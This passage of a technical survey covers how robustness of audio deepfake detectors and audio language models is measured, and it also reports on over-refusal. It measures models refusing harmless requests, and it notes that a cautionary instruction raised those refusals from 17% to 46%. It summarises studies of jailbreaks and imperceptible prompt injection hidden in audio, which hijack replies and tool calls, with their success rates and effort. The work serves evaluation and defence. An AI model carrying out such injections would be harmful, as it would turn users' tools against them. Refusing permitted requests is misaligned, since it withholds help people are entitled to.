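PGD's search was also weak. At ε = 0.002, it misled Nes2Net-X 62% of the time, compared with 87% for AutoAttack. But the valid evasion rate was about 19% for both attacks, perhaps because AutoAttack isn't designed to preserve speech either. TruMix looks 34 points easier to mislead than Nes2Net-X under PGD, but only 12 points easier under AutoAttack.

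An average can also hide a condition under which a detector fails badly. *From Scores to Evidence* (2026) tested detectors built on three speech models under 24 ordinary distortions. The average equal error rates (explained below) were close, at 12.8% for HuBERT and 14.8% for WavLM. But HuBERT's worst result was 31% and WavLM's was 71%, when a filter removed the sound below 2.5 kHz.

### Equal error rate and ROC area

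Most detector studies report scores that don't depend on a particular threshold. Suppose a detector gives higher scores to recordings that seem more genuine, and accepts those at or above a threshold τ. Raising τ rejects more genuine speech, and lowering it accepts more fakes. The equal error rate (EER) is the error rate at the threshold where the two are equal:

$$\mathrm{EER}=P\big(s(\text{genuine})<\tau^{*}\big)=P\big(s(\text{fake})\ge\tau^{*}\big)$$

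The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the share of genuine recordings accepted against the share of fakes accepted, at every threshold. The area under it is the probability that a random genuine recording scores higher than a random fake, with ties counting half, so guessing gives 0.5.

In a hypothetical example, five genuine recordings score 4, 6, 7, 8 and 9, and five fakes score 0, 1, 2, 3 and 5. An attack then raises every fake's score by 5.5.

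| Measure | Before the attack | After the attack |
|---|---|---|
| EER | 20% (threshold 4.5) | 60% (threshold 7.25) |
| ROC area | 0.96 | 0.40 |
| Fakes accepted at a threshold of 4.5 | 20% | 100% |

An area below 0.5 means that the detector tends to rank fakes above genuine speech. Uddin, Farooq and Malik (2025) found this in *Adversarial Attacks on Audio Deepfake Detection*, which tested six detectors that take raw audio on five datasets. PGD lowered the average ROC area from 0.75 to 0.09 and raised the EER from 30% to 87%. Random noise lowered the area only to 0.52, because it hides the difference between real and fake speech, while PGD keeps pushing scores in the wrong direction after that difference is gone.

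A defender can't solve this by reversing the detector's decisions. That would ruin the results on unmodified recordings, and an attacker could respond by stopping the attack once the fakes had ordinary scores.

The benchmark's result is also hard to place on a robustness curve because Uddin and colleagues list five budgets from 0.003 to 0.06 but don't explain how they combined them. They also give a step size of 20, which is presumably the number of steps.

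Some of their other figures are impossible. A ROC curve never falls, so an EER of e limits the area A to

$$(1-e)^2\le A\le 1-e^2$$

With an EER of 87%, the area must be between 0.02 and 0.24, so 0.09 is possible. But one detector that takes spectrograms has a reported area of 0.51 and an EER of 24%, which requires an area of at least 0.58. Averaging over attack budgets can't explain the mismatch, because the limits also hold for averages.

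### The threshold moves

Neither score keeps the threshold fixed under attack. The ROC area covers every threshold, and the evaluator finds the EER's threshold after the attack, using the correct labels of the attacked recordings. A detector in use has to keep its existing threshold. In the example, the EER after the attack is 60%, but a detector that keeps its original threshold accepts every fake.

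In *When EER Hides Deployment Failure*, Zhou and Wang (2026) compared a detector's EER with its error at a fixed threshold, without any attack. They set the threshold on one dataset and applied it unchanged to recordings collected online. The EER on those recordings was 11.2%, but at the old threshold the detector rejected 78.7% of genuine speech and accepted 0.3% of fakes, for an average error rate of 39.5%.

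The same problem affects results reported only as EERs. In *Training Speech Deepfake Detectors Against Worst-Case Filters*, Alavi (2026) learned a filter for each detector and applied it to all the fakes, which raised the EER on online recordings from 11.0% to 37.2%. The filter therefore makes real and fake speech much harder to separate, but the EER doesn't measure how many fakes would get past a threshold chosen beforehand. The attack also had no perceptual limit, so some of the filtered speech may sound odd.

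*Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* uses a more practical definition of success. It sets the threshold at the equal-error point and counts an attack as successful if a fake the detector had caught now scores at or above that threshold. Evaluators should report both error rates at a threshold fixed in advance, along with the equal error rate (EER) or the area under the ROC curve.

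### Two different areas

Papers often shorten the area under the ROC curve to "AUC", which readers can easily mistake for the area under the robustness curve. The ROC area is measured across decision thresholds for a fixed attack, whereas the robustness area is measured across attack budgets, usually with a fixed decision rule. A later section gives the formulas for the robustness area.

A detector can have a ROC area of 0.98 on clean recordings and still fail at the smallest attack budget. ROC area and attack budget can also be combined in one measure by computing the ROC area at each budget, plotting it against ε and taking the area under that second curve. Naming both axes avoids ambiguity, because "AUC under attack" could mean either the ROC area at one budget or the average over all of them.

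### What two budgets can show

In *Adaptive Compression and Targeted Perturbation*, Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a detector to resist perturbations between 4 and 8 kHz, where they expected signs of synthesis to be strongest. They compared it with an undefended baseline at two L∞ budgets.

| Test | Baseline EER | Defended EER |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 1.19% | 0.53% |
| PGD, ε = 0.002 | 11.42% | 3.81% |
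| PGD below 4 kHz only, ε = 0.005 | 22.10% | 7.93% |

The defended detector does better at both budgets. If each detector's three results lay on a single curve that never falls, the defended detector's average EER from 0 to 0.005 would be between 2.5% and 6.3%, and the baseline's between 7.3% and 17.8%. These ranges don't overlap, so the defended detector would rank higher whatever the shapes of the curves between the points, but the size of its advantage would depend on those shapes.

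But the second attack also avoids the frequencies that the training protected, so the rise from 3.81% to 7.93% could come from the larger budget, the different frequencies or both. Running both attacks at both budgets would separate the two effects. An attack that can use every frequency at 0.005 could also do more damage than one confined to the lower half, so 7.93% is only a lower bound on the worst case. Cui and colleagues don't give the number of steps for either attack, which makes it hard to judge how close the attacks came to the worst case.

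Nor do the results reveal what happens beyond 0.005. The detector trained on perturbations of up to 0.01, twice the largest budget in the test. One of Durgule's image classifiers collapsed at twice its training budget, and a similar collapse here would lie entirely outside the tested range. (These budgets apply to the detector's spectrogram input, so 0.002 here is not the same attack strength as 0.002 in *MixedTruth*.)

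## Audio language models: scoring replies and counting the cost of an attack

An audio language model takes in sound, often with a typed request, and replies in free text. A user might give it a recording of a meeting and ask for a summary. Many different summaries would be acceptable, and there are also many ways to refuse a dangerous request. These replies can't be scored against a single correct answer, as a detector's verdict can, so researchers must define what counts as a successful attack before they can measure its success rate.

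### What counts as success

The simplest rule looks for a particular string in the reply, though "exact match" can mean two things. Ziv, Lapid and Sipper (2025), in *Breaking Audio Large Language Models by Attacking Only the Encoder*, required the whole reply to match the attacker's phrase, ignoring capitals and punctuation. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection*, only required the phrase to appear somewhere in the reply, which is easier to achieve. (This is a different group from the Chen and colleagues who studied speaker recognition.)

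Ziv and colleagues report that, at an L∞ budget of 0.02, average success rates were 73% to 93% for three phrases and 0% for random noise. For the phrase with the lowest rate, they also counted common misspellings as successes, so its rate would be the same or lower without them.

Reply length can also be the measure of success. *Never Stop Speaking* (2026) studies an attack meant to make a model talk for as long as possible, and counts a success when the reply reaches the maximum length. Random noise again scores zero. The evaluator sets the maximum, so a higher one might lower the success rate.

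These rules don't work well when the attacker wants the model to comply with a request it should refuse, because compliance has no fixed wording. *Sparse Tokens Suffice* (2026) therefore reports two rates. One is the share of replies that don't start with a refusal phrase from a list, and the other is the share that a second language model, the judge, labels as compliant. The first rate counts gibberish as a success, along with any refusal whose wording isn't on the list.

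### One attack, two success rates

Chen and colleagues tested whether instructions hidden in a recording could make a model misbehave while it was helping an unsuspecting user. They tried each of ten target replies on each of 13 models, using 100 user requests that they hadn't used to make the perturbation, for a total of 13,000 trials. They checked each reply for the target string, and three language models judged whether the reply showed the intended behaviour. For three models that can use tools such as web search, they checked the tool call instead.

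| Test | Target string appeared | Intended behaviour occurred |
|---|---|---|
| 13 models, no tools (range of averages) | 89–95% | 84–94% |
| 3 models with tools (range of averages) | 90–96% | 79–96% |
| Voxtral-Mini, two tools in a row | 89% | 59% |
| Gemma-3n, 1-minute recording | 100% | 97% |
| Gemma-3n, 5-minute recording | 95% | 76% |
| Gemma-3n, 10-minute recording | 66% | 58% |

The rates differ because a model can produce the string without doing what the attacker wants. Two of the models sometimes stated a falsehood and then corrected it. Voxtral-Mini often asked the user for confirmation before using the second tool. It made the tool calls in 63% of trials, 97% of those had valid syntax, and 96% of the valid ones ran correctly, so the full action succeeded in 59% of trials. At least 30% of its trials must therefore have contained the string without the full action.

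The reverse also happens. On one web search test, Phi-4-Multimodal produced the string in 89% of trials but carried out the search in 91%.

No fixed correction converts the string rate into the behaviour rate, because the gap between them varies. On Gemma-3n, it was 3 points for one-minute recordings, 19 for five-minute ones and 8 for ten-minute ones. The behaviour rate is closer to what a victim would care about, but the string rate is easy to compute and anyone can reproduce it exactly, so it makes sense to publish both.

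### How much the audio changed

Chen and colleagues measured distortion on a separate set of 15 recordings and five models. The average SNR was 29.3 dB for speech, 28.6 dB for everyday sounds and 30.1 dB for music. They also reported mel-cepstral distance, which compares the broad shapes of two recordings' spectra and is zero when they are identical. The distance was 4.2 for speech, 2.4 for everyday sounds and 2.8 for music.

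These SNRs aren't comparable with the 30 dB budgets used for speech recognisers. The attack makes the recording sound as if it came from an echoey room, and the SNR is measured against an echoey copy of the original, so the added echo doesn't count as distortion. If the echo alone changed the recording by 30% of its norm, a further perturbation at 30 dB would add only about 3%, but the SNR against the untouched recording would be about 10 dB. Excluding the echo may be reasonable if listeners accept it as natural.

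The search penalised distortion but didn't cap it, so the 30 dB figure is a result of the search rather than a budget set in advance. These success rates therefore don't correspond to a fixed distortion budget on a robustness curve.

### When the judge is wrong

A judge can make two kinds of error. Let q₁ be the share of real successes that it recognises and q₀ the share of failures that it recognises. If the true success rate is θ, the judged rate is

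$$p = \theta q_1 + (1-\theta)(1-q_0)$$

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives an example in which the judge misses 10% of positives and wrongly accepts 30% of negatives. With that judge, an attack that never works appears to succeed 30% of the time, and one that always works appears to succeed 90% of the time. Solving for θ gives the corrected rate:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

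The correction needs human labels, and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that using one set of error rates for several models can reverse a comparison between them. Suppose the judge correctly counts 90% of successful attacks on both models, but also counts 30% of failed attacks on model A and 10% on model B as successes. If the true attack success rates are 40% for A and 50% for B, the judged rates are 54% and 50%. Correcting both with A's error rates gives 40% for A and 33% for B, so B looks safer although it is more vulnerable.

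How bad are judges in practice? *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four of them with human labels on replies from attacked text models, and found them only slightly better than chance. But people had labelled only replies that another judge had already flagged as harmful, which leaves out the easy refusals. Accuracy on all replies would probably be higher. Of the 6,642 flagged replies, people seem to have rated only 1,437 as harmful, or 22%. (The paper prints 78% beside that count, but its other figures suggest that the percentages are swapped.)

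Adding more judges may not help much, because on several kinds of request the four judges nearly all agreed and were still consistently wrong. Averaging three judges, as Chen and colleagues did, therefore does not replace checking a sample by hand.

Feng, Li Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models*, did check their judge against human annotators. Cohen's kappa was 0.86, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. That is reassuring, but kappa combines false positives and false negatives, so readers can't use it to correct the success rates.

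### Effort as a second budget

Two attacks with the same perturbation limit can take very different amounts of work. That work may be optimisation steps, queries to the model or repeated attempts, which aren't interchangeable.

Chen and colleagues used 2,000 or 3,000 steps, depending on the type of model, and Ziv and colleagues used 30,000. Ziv and colleagues ran only the part of the model that processes sound, so 1,000 steps took about two minutes, compared with seven and a half minutes for the whole model. At the faster speed, 30,000 steps take about an hour. The resulting perturbation works on many recordings, and the time averages just over a second for each of the 3,000 recordings in the test.

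*ARENA* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2026) allows up to 30 rounds of refinement per request and reports averages of 9 to 12.5 attempts. Each attempt can query the model twice, once to check what the model heard and once with the actual request, so the number of queries may be twice the number of attempts.

Feng and colleagues measure cost in seconds per request. Offline time covers preparing the audio, and online time covers running the model and judging the reply. They divide the total by the time for an unmodified request to get a slowdown factor. These are averages over 100 harmful requests and ten open models without a defence:

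| Attack | Success rate | Offline | Online | Total | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.1% | 0.3 s | 3.0 s | 3.3 s | 1.0 |
| Best of three ways to reword the request | 37.6% | 5.2 s | 6.8 s | 11.9 s | 3.6 |
| 20 versions in different voices | 45.8% | 43.5 s | 31.4 s | 74.8 s | 22.5 |
| 20 versions with different audio processing | 22.3% | 33.5 s | 25.0 s | 58.5 s | 17.6 |

Trying 20 voices has the highest success rate of the attacks. Its rate is eight points higher than that of rewording, but it takes more than six times as long, so an attacker in a hurry would reword. An evaluator looking for the worst case would try both.

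### Success after many attempts

If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, at least one of n attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, the formula used earlier for random search. With p = 7.1% and n = 20, this gives 77%, far above the 45.8% that Feng and colleagues measured with different voices and the 22.3% they measured with different processing.

Much of the error with voices comes from pooling ten very different models. Applying the formula to each model separately and averaging the results gives 51%. But that average is only close to 45.8% because large errors cancel out:

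| Model | Unmodified request | After 20 voices | Predicted by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 22% | 55% | 99% |
| Voxtral-Small | 19% | 66% | 99% |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 2% | 53% | 33% |
| Fun-Audio-Chat | 0% | 44% | 0% |

On the first two models, the formula's prediction is too high because some requests work on almost any attempt and others almost never do, so repeating the hard ones gains little. On the last two, the prediction is too low because the model's response to the unmodified request is a poor predictor of its response to other voices.

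*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) deals with the first problem by giving each request its own success probability, drawn from a beta distribution with parameters α and β. If B is the beta function, the expected success rate after n attempts is

$$P_n = 1-\frac{B(\alpha,\,\beta+n)}{B(\alpha,\,\beta)}$$

An evaluator can estimate α and β from a few attempts per request and then predict the attack's success rate after many attempts. For example, α = 0.355 and β = 4.645 give a success rate of 7.1% after one attempt and 45.8% after 20. Many other distributions would fit those two percentages, so a real estimate needs several attempts on every request.

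Attempts can also fail to be independent in other ways. Feng and colleagues ran the models with greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next word, so sending the same recording 20 times should give the same reply 20 times. Another attempt has a new chance of success only if the audio changes. In He and colleagues' main test, each attempt learns from the last, so later attempts may be more likely to succeed than the first. Even in their simpler test, which tried up to 16 renderings of the same sound, the attempts were not independent. Success rose from 49% to 85% on the hardest of three models, where the formula predicts more than 99.9%.

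Repeated attempts also give the judge more chances to be wrong. If it wrongly accepts 1% of failed replies, and its errors are independent, 20 failed attempts produce at least one false success 18% of the time. That is close to the 22.3% for audio processing, although real errors probably cluster on the same requests. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the attack with the most attempts had the highest reported success rate, but the lowest after correction for false positives.

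He and colleagues reduce this problem by using one judge during the search and another, Llama Guard 3, to score the final result once. The search can't optimize for the second judge's mistakes, but it can still benefit from mistakes both judges make. Llama Guard 3 was also one of the four judges that did poorly in *A Coin Flip for Safety*.

### What a comparable report needs

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many comparisons of attack success rates use rates that measure different things. To compare these rates for audio language models, a reader needs at least the success criterion, the judge and its error rate, the perturbation limit, the effort limit and the rate on unmodified audio. None of the three main 2026 studies gives all of these.

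| | Chen and colleagues | Feng and colleagues | He and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success criterion | String match and behaviour | Judged compliance | Judged compliance based on the audio |
| Judge's error rate | Not given | Agreement with people only | Not given |
| Perturbation limit | No cap; distortion measured | Cap on word error rate, no SNR | None, as the audio is newly generated |
| Effort limit | 2,000 or 3,000 steps | 20 attempts, with time in seconds | 30 refinements |
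| Rate on unmodified audio | Not given | 7.1% | No equivalent; 23–30% before refinement |

The missing rate on unmodified audio matters most for behaviour that models also show on their own. One behaviour that Chen and colleagues tried to cause was refusing a harmless request. Feng and colleagues found that their ten models refused 17% of harmless requests without an attack, and one model refused 56%. The requests in that study touched on sensitive topics, so models would probably refuse fewer ordinary questions about a recording, but an evaluator should measure that rate instead of assuming it is zero.

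The refusal rate on harmless requests also measures how well a model handles ordinary inputs, as clean accuracy does for a classifier. Giving the models a cautionary instruction cut the success rate of the 20-voice attack from 45.8% to 9.8%, but raised the refusal rate on harmless requests from 17% to 46%.

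## Area under the curve: formulas and a worked example

Attacking a model at several budgets produces a robustness curve, but a leaderboard or an abstract usually has room for only one number per model. The area under the curve is a common way to get that number. It is a weighted average of the model's robustness across budgets, and two reasonable choices of weights can rank the same models differently.

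### The trapezoidal rule

Suppose the evaluator tests budgets ε₀ < ε₁ < … < ε_K and measures attacked accuracies a₀, a₁, …, a_K. Joining the points with straight lines turns each interval into a trapezoid, and the total area is

$$\text{Area} = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{a_{k-1}+a_k}{2}\,(\epsilon_k-\epsilon_{k-1})$$

Dividing by the length of the range gives the average accuracy over it:

$$\bar a = \frac{\text{Area}}{\epsilon_K-\epsilon_0}$$

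Here are two invented sound classifiers under an L∞ attack:

| | ε = 0 | ε = 0.001 | ε = 0.002 | ε = 0.004 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 96% | 70% | 30% | 0% |
| Model B | 80% | 60% | 45% | 20% |

A's accuracy averages 83% between 0 and 0.001 and 50% between 0.001 and 0.002. Its average up to 0.002 is therefore 66.5%, compared with 61.3% for B. The interval from 0.002 to 0.004 is twice as long, so A's 15% average there counts twice. Up to 0.004, A averages (83 + 50 + 2 × 15)/4 = 40.8% and B averages 46.9%, so extending the range from 0.002 to 0.004 puts B ahead.

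The curves cross at about 0.0014, but B's average doesn't exceed A's until the range reaches about 0.0027, because the area B gains after the crossing must first offset the area it lost before it. If the range ends between those two points, A has the higher average even though B is more accurate at the largest budget.

Real models can also change rank as the budget grows. Dong and colleagues tested image classifiers in 2019, including one called TRADES and one trained on PGD examples. TRADES was the more accurate of the two at a budget of 0.05 and the less accurate at 0.15. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, compared four robust training methods. Ordinary adversarial training had the lowest error rate at a budget of 1/255, at 38%, and the highest at 8/255, at 92%. They also proved that for any two sets of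 budgets with none in common, there are data and two classifiers such that one classifier does better at every budget in the first set and the other does better at every budget in the second. So even if one classifier does better at every budget tested, the other may do better at budgets in between.

### What the area means for a classifier

For a classifier, the area has a second meaning. Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Curves*, defined the curve as the share of inputs on which some perturbation within the budget causes an error. Let dᵢ be the size of the smallest perturbation that defeats the model on recording i, with dᵢ = 0 if the model is already wrong. The model withstands a budget of ε only if dᵢ is larger than ε, so its accuracy is

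$$a(\epsilon)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\{d_i>\epsilon\}$$

Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, build their evaluation on this form. Each term equals 1 until ε reaches dᵢ and 0 from then on. Its integral from 0 to ε_max is therefore dᵢ, or ε_max if dᵢ lies beyond the range. Averaging over the recordings gives

$$\frac{1}{\epsilon_{\max}}\int_0^{\epsilon_{\max}} a(\epsilon)\,d\epsilon=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\min(d_i,\epsilon_{\max})}{\epsilon_{\max}}$$

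The average accuracy equals the mean, over recordings, of the size of the smallest harmful perturbation divided by the largest budget, with each ratio capped at 1.

The first section's minimum-norm example had five recordings with smallest perturbations of 0, 0.0004, 0.0012, 0.003 and 0.008. With ε_max = 0.005, the last one is capped at 0.005. The five values then average 0.00192, which is 38.4% of ε_max.

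An evaluator who tested only ε = 0, 0.001 and 0.005 would have measured accuracies of 80%, 60% and 20%, and the trapezoidal rule would have given 46%. The 7.6-point difference comes entirely from the coarse grid. A minimum-norm attack avoids this error because the evaluator can average the distances directly. With an attack that needs a fixed budget, the evaluator can nearly eliminate the error by using repeated halving to find each recording's smallest successful budget, as Dong and colleagues did.

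Like attacked accuracy itself, the measured area is an upper bound, apart from any error due to the grid.

Very different models can have the same mean distance. Suppose every recording has d = 0.002 for one model, while half have d = 0 and half have d = 0.004 for another. Both models average 50% accuracy over budgets from 0 to 0.004, but the first drops from 100% at a budget of 0.001 to 0% at 0.003, while the second stays at 50%. Liang, Liang and colleagues (2023) argue in *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* that accuracy at one preset budget is often a bad measure and that the distance for each input is more informative. The area keeps only the mean of those distances, so evaluators should publish the full list or at least the curve.

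The area also depends on the norm used. Göpfert and colleagues showed that switching norms only stretches or squeezes the curve for a linear classifier, but can also change its shape for other classifiers. Risse and colleagues added that even two linear classifiers can have curves that cross under one norm but not under another. A model with the larger L∞ area may therefore have the smaller L2 area.

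### Why word error rate is different

A transcript can get gradually worse as the perturbation grows, so there is usually no single perturbation size at which a speech recogniser goes from right to wrong. The area under a WER curve is still an average over budgets, but it no longer measures a distance to failure.

Consider three recordings, each attacked at budgets from 0 to ε_max. On the first, WER jumps from 0% to 100% halfway through the range. On the second, it rises steadily from 0% to 100%. On the third, it stays at 0% for three quarters of the range and then jumps to 200%, because the recogniser starts adding words. All three average 50%, although the first error comes at half the range on one, almost immediately on another and at three quarters on the last. (Lower is better here, unlike for accuracy.)

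To measure a distance for each recording, an evaluator can define failure as a WER above a threshold and find the smallest perturbation that causes it. The area under the curve of the fraction of recordings that haven't failed then has the same meaning as for a classifier. With a threshold of 50%, the distances in the example are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.75 of the range. A different threshold would give different distances, so the evaluator should choose it in advance.

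### Variants and what they correct

The plain average counts every correct answer equally, even when the model could have guessed it or is no longer good enough to use. Several variants adjust for factors like these.

**Area above chance.** Woods, Chen and Teuscher (2019), in *Adversarial Explanations for Understanding Image Classification Decisions and Improved Neural Network Robustness*, proposed the accuracy-robustness area (ARA). It is the area between the model's curve and the accuracy of a naive classifier that ignores its input. The range has no preset end and runs until the model does no better than the naive classifier. If the curve falls in a roughly straight line, then

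$$\mathrm{ARA}\approx\tfrac12\,S\,(A-N_0)$$

where A is the clean accuracy, N₀ is the naive accuracy and S is the perturbation size at which the two curves meet.

ARA removes credit for guessing and doesn't require the evaluator to choose ε_max, but it can give a lot of weight to large perturbations. Woods and colleagues compared their own image classifier with an adversarially trained one. Theirs had a clean accuracy of 68.4% and an ARA of 0.0197, while the other had 90.9% and 0.0124. Theirs had the higher ARA because it kept some predictive power up to perturbations of about 0.07, compared with 0.03 for the other. But the other classifier was more accurate at every perturbation size below about 0.013, which they say is generally impossible to notice, so it is the better choice when the concern is hidden attacks.

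**Division by clean accuracy.** Kunhardt, Deza and Poggio (2021), in *The Effects of Image Distribution and Task on Adversarial Robustness*, wanted to know whether models that recognise handwritten digits are more robust than models that recognise objects. The digit models were right about 99% of the time before any attack and the object models about 80%. To stop this head start from deciding the result, they divided the average by the accuracy at the start of the range:

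$$R=\frac{1}{a(\epsilon_0)\,(\epsilon_1-\epsilon_0)}\int_{\epsilon_0}^{\epsilon_1}a(\epsilon)\,d\epsilon$$

R equals 1 if accuracy never falls. Comparing R across tasks can be misleading when their chance accuracies differ, for example when one task has two classes and the other has ten.

**Only usable performance.** McCoppin, Dawson and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness with Expected Viable Performance*, count only the budgets at which accuracy is at least a threshold τ. Their example is a machine that sorts mail by reading handwriting. If an error rate above 5% makes it cost more than it saves, nobody cares whether an attack leaves it 60% or 40% accurate. When there is no such practical limit, they suggest a default for C classes:

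$$\tau=\frac1C+0.5\sqrt{\frac1C\left(1-\frac1C\right)}$$

This gives 75% for two classes and 9% for 50.

The choice of τ can change which model scores best. On a set of small photographs, McCoppin and colleagues found that an ordinarily trained model scored best when τ was above about 95%. Between 85% and 95%, a model trained against small perturbations was best, and as τ fell further, the best models were those trained against increasingly large perturbations. A threshold also means that a tiny difference in accuracy can change the score a lot. When τ is 50%, a model that is 50.1% accurate over a wide range of budgets gets full credit for that range, while a model that is 49.9% accurate gets none.

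The **plain average** is still in use. *Streaming Adversarial Robustness in Fuzzy ARTMAP* (Cairns, Brito da Silva and colleagues, 2026) applies it to image classifiers that learn from each example only once. The average covers attack budgets from 0.05 to 0.35, so it leaves out everything below 0.05, including the clean point.

*ARB4WM* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) uses a plain average to summarize attacks on agents that control simulated robots from camera images. The average is called "clean-normalized", but it is divided by a fixed constant instead of each agent's clean score. On one set of tasks the constant is 1,000, and the agents' clean scores range from 859 to 943. An agent whose score never fell under attack would therefore get between 0.86 and 0.94, depending on its clean score, whereas Kunhardt and colleagues' formula would give it exactly 1.

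The table applies these variants to models A and B, assuming 50 equally common classes. For comparison, every row except the last covers budgets from 0 to 0.004 and divides by the length of that range. (The full ARA would continue beyond 0.004 for model B, which is still well above chance there.)

| Variant | What it corrects for | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | Length of the range | 40.8% | 46.9% |
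| Area above chance | Lucky guesses | 38.8% | 44.9% |
| Divided by clean accuracy | Different starting points | 42.4% | 58.6% |
| Accuracy of at least 50% only | Performance too poor to use | 28.3% | 26.7% |
| Plain average from 0.001 to 0.004 | Length of the range, without the clean point | 26.7% | 39.2% |

B leads in every row except the one with a threshold. Leaving out the clean point raises B's lead from 6 points to more than 12, because it removes the interval where A was furthest ahead.

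### How dividing by clean accuracy can favour a poor model

A recording the model gets wrong without an attack has d = 0 and adds nothing to the area. Dividing the area from ε = 0 by clean accuracy is therefore the same as averaging min(dᵢ, ε_max)/ε_max over only the recordings the model originally got right. A weak model may get only the easiest recordings right, and those are often the hardest to attack.

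Suppose a good model scores 90%, 60% and 34% at three evenly spaced budgets, starting at zero, and a poor one scores 40%, 36% and 32%. The good model is more accurate at every budget, and its average is 61%, compared with 36% for the poor model. Dividing each average by the model's clean accuracy reverses the ranking, giving the good model 68% and the poor one 90%. A classifier that answers "dog" to everything would get 100%, because attacks can't change its answers.

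Kunhardt and colleagues' measure suits their question of how quickly accuracy falls from its starting point, but it's a bad way to choose a model to use. Evaluators who report it should also report the clean accuracy, so that readers can multiply the two to recover the plain average.

(Their results also show why a formula can't make up for a weak attack. They used a single-step attack, and accuracy on some of the object models rose again at large budgets. They put this down to the images becoming so distorted that accuracy drifted back towards chance, but a rising curve means that the attack missed some errors, so the areas were too large.)

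### Three averages of one speech recogniser

The codec study by Prescott and colleagues included a test of Whisper without a codec, on clean speech and under PGD attacks at five budgets. These results are enough to show how much the averaging method matters. Every average is a weighted sum of the same WERs, so the table gives the weight each budget receives.

| ε | Whisper WER | Weight on a linear axis | Weight in a plain mean | Weight on a log axis |
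|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.25% | 0.25% | – | – |
| 0.0001 | 6.75% | 2.5% | 20% | 21.7% |
| 0.001 | 38.46% | 12.25% | 20% | 36.9% |
| 0.005 | 76.78% | 22.5% | 20% | 21.7% |
| 0.01 | 82.09% | 37.5% | 20% | 13.1% |
| 0.02 | 95.52% | 25% | 20% | 6.5% |
| **Average WER** | | **76.8%** | **59.9%** | **49.3%** |

The linear average is the normalised trapezoidal area from 0 to 0.02. About 58% of that area comes from the last interval, between 0.01 and 0.02, where the perturbation is plainly audible. The two intervals below 0.001 contribute 1.4%, although Whisper's WER rises more than sevenfold across them.

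The plain mean gives the five nonzero budgets equal weight, so it depends on which budgets the evaluator tested. Adding a budget at 0.015 would raise the mean without any change to the model or the attack.

The log average replaces each ε in the trapezoidal formula with log ε, so the interval from 0.0001 to 0.001 counts as much as the interval from 0.001 to 0.01. This gives more weight to quiet perturbations, which lowers Whisper's average WER to 49.3%.

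For wav2vec 2.0, the same three methods give 22.5%, 18.1% and 14.0%. Whisper's scores are about 3.3 to 3.5 times as high, so the choice of axis changes the scores a lot but doesn't change the ranking. The ranking stays the same because wav2vec 2.0 had the lower WER at every budget tested, and a curve that is lower throughout a range has the lower average over that range under any weighting.

The length of the ε range matters as much as the choice of axis. On a linear axis, Whisper's average WER is 20.9% up to ε = 0.001, 50.3% up to 0.005, 64.9% up to 0.01 and 76.8% up to 0.02. An area under the curve is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper also reports the range.

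### How much the grid leaves unknown

The trapezoidal rule assumes that WER changes in a straight line between tested budgets. It may not, but worst-case WER can't fall as the budget grows, and this puts limits on the error. If the measured curve also never falls, the lowest possible average comes from holding WER at its left-hand value across each interval, and the highest comes from using the right-hand value:

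$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} a_{k-1}\,\frac{\epsilon_k-\epsilon_{k-1}}{\epsilon_K-\epsilon_0}\;\le\;\bar a\;\le\;\sum_{k=1}^{K} a_k\,\frac{\epsilon_k-\epsilon_{k-1}}{\epsilon_K-\epsilon_0}$$

where a now stands for WER. For Whisper, the linear average must be between 68.3% and 85.4%, and for wav2vec 2.0, between 18.3% and 26.8%. The ranges are far apart, so untested budgets can't reverse the ranking for this attack. But quoting Whisper's average as 76.83% would suggest much more precision than six points can provide.

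The same calculation shows where another test would help most. Each interval's uncertainty is proportional to its length times the change in WER across it. On the linear axis, the interval from 0.001 to 0.005 accounts for 7.7 of the 17.1 points of uncertainty, so the best place for another test is 0.003. On the log axis, the widest gap is between 0.0001 and 0.001.

McCoppin and colleagues checked their grid of attack budgets by making it finer until the area stopped changing. On their image model, this happened once the L2 budgets were less than 0.2 apart, and they recommend a spacing of 0.1 or less. They also point out that PGD's steps must be smaller than the gap between budgets, or the attack will be coarser than the grid.

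### Why the clean point doesn't fit on a log axis

A log axis can't include clean speech, because clean speech has an attack budget of zero and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. An evaluator has to start at some small positive budget instead, and the average depends on which one.

Suppose Prescott and colleagues had also tested ε = 0.00001 and measured a WER of 5.25%, the same as on clean audio. This would extend the range by a factor of ten, almost all of it at budgets where the attack has little effect, and would cut Whisper's log average from 49.3% to 36.2%. Extending the range by another factor of ten would cut it to 29.0%. As the smallest budget approaches zero, the average approaches the clean WER, however high the WER is at larger budgets.

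A decibel axis has the same problem because it is also logarithmic. Clean speech has no perturbation, so its SNR is infinite. For a recording with an rms level of 0.1, the ε range from 0.0001 to 0.02 corresponds to SNRs from 60 dB down to 14 dB. Averaging evenly over those 46 dB gives the same result as averaging evenly over log ε.

Plotting the clean result at an arbitrary position, such as 80 dB, and including it in the area gives it a weight that depends entirely on that position. It's simpler to report the clean WER separately and state both ends of the range.

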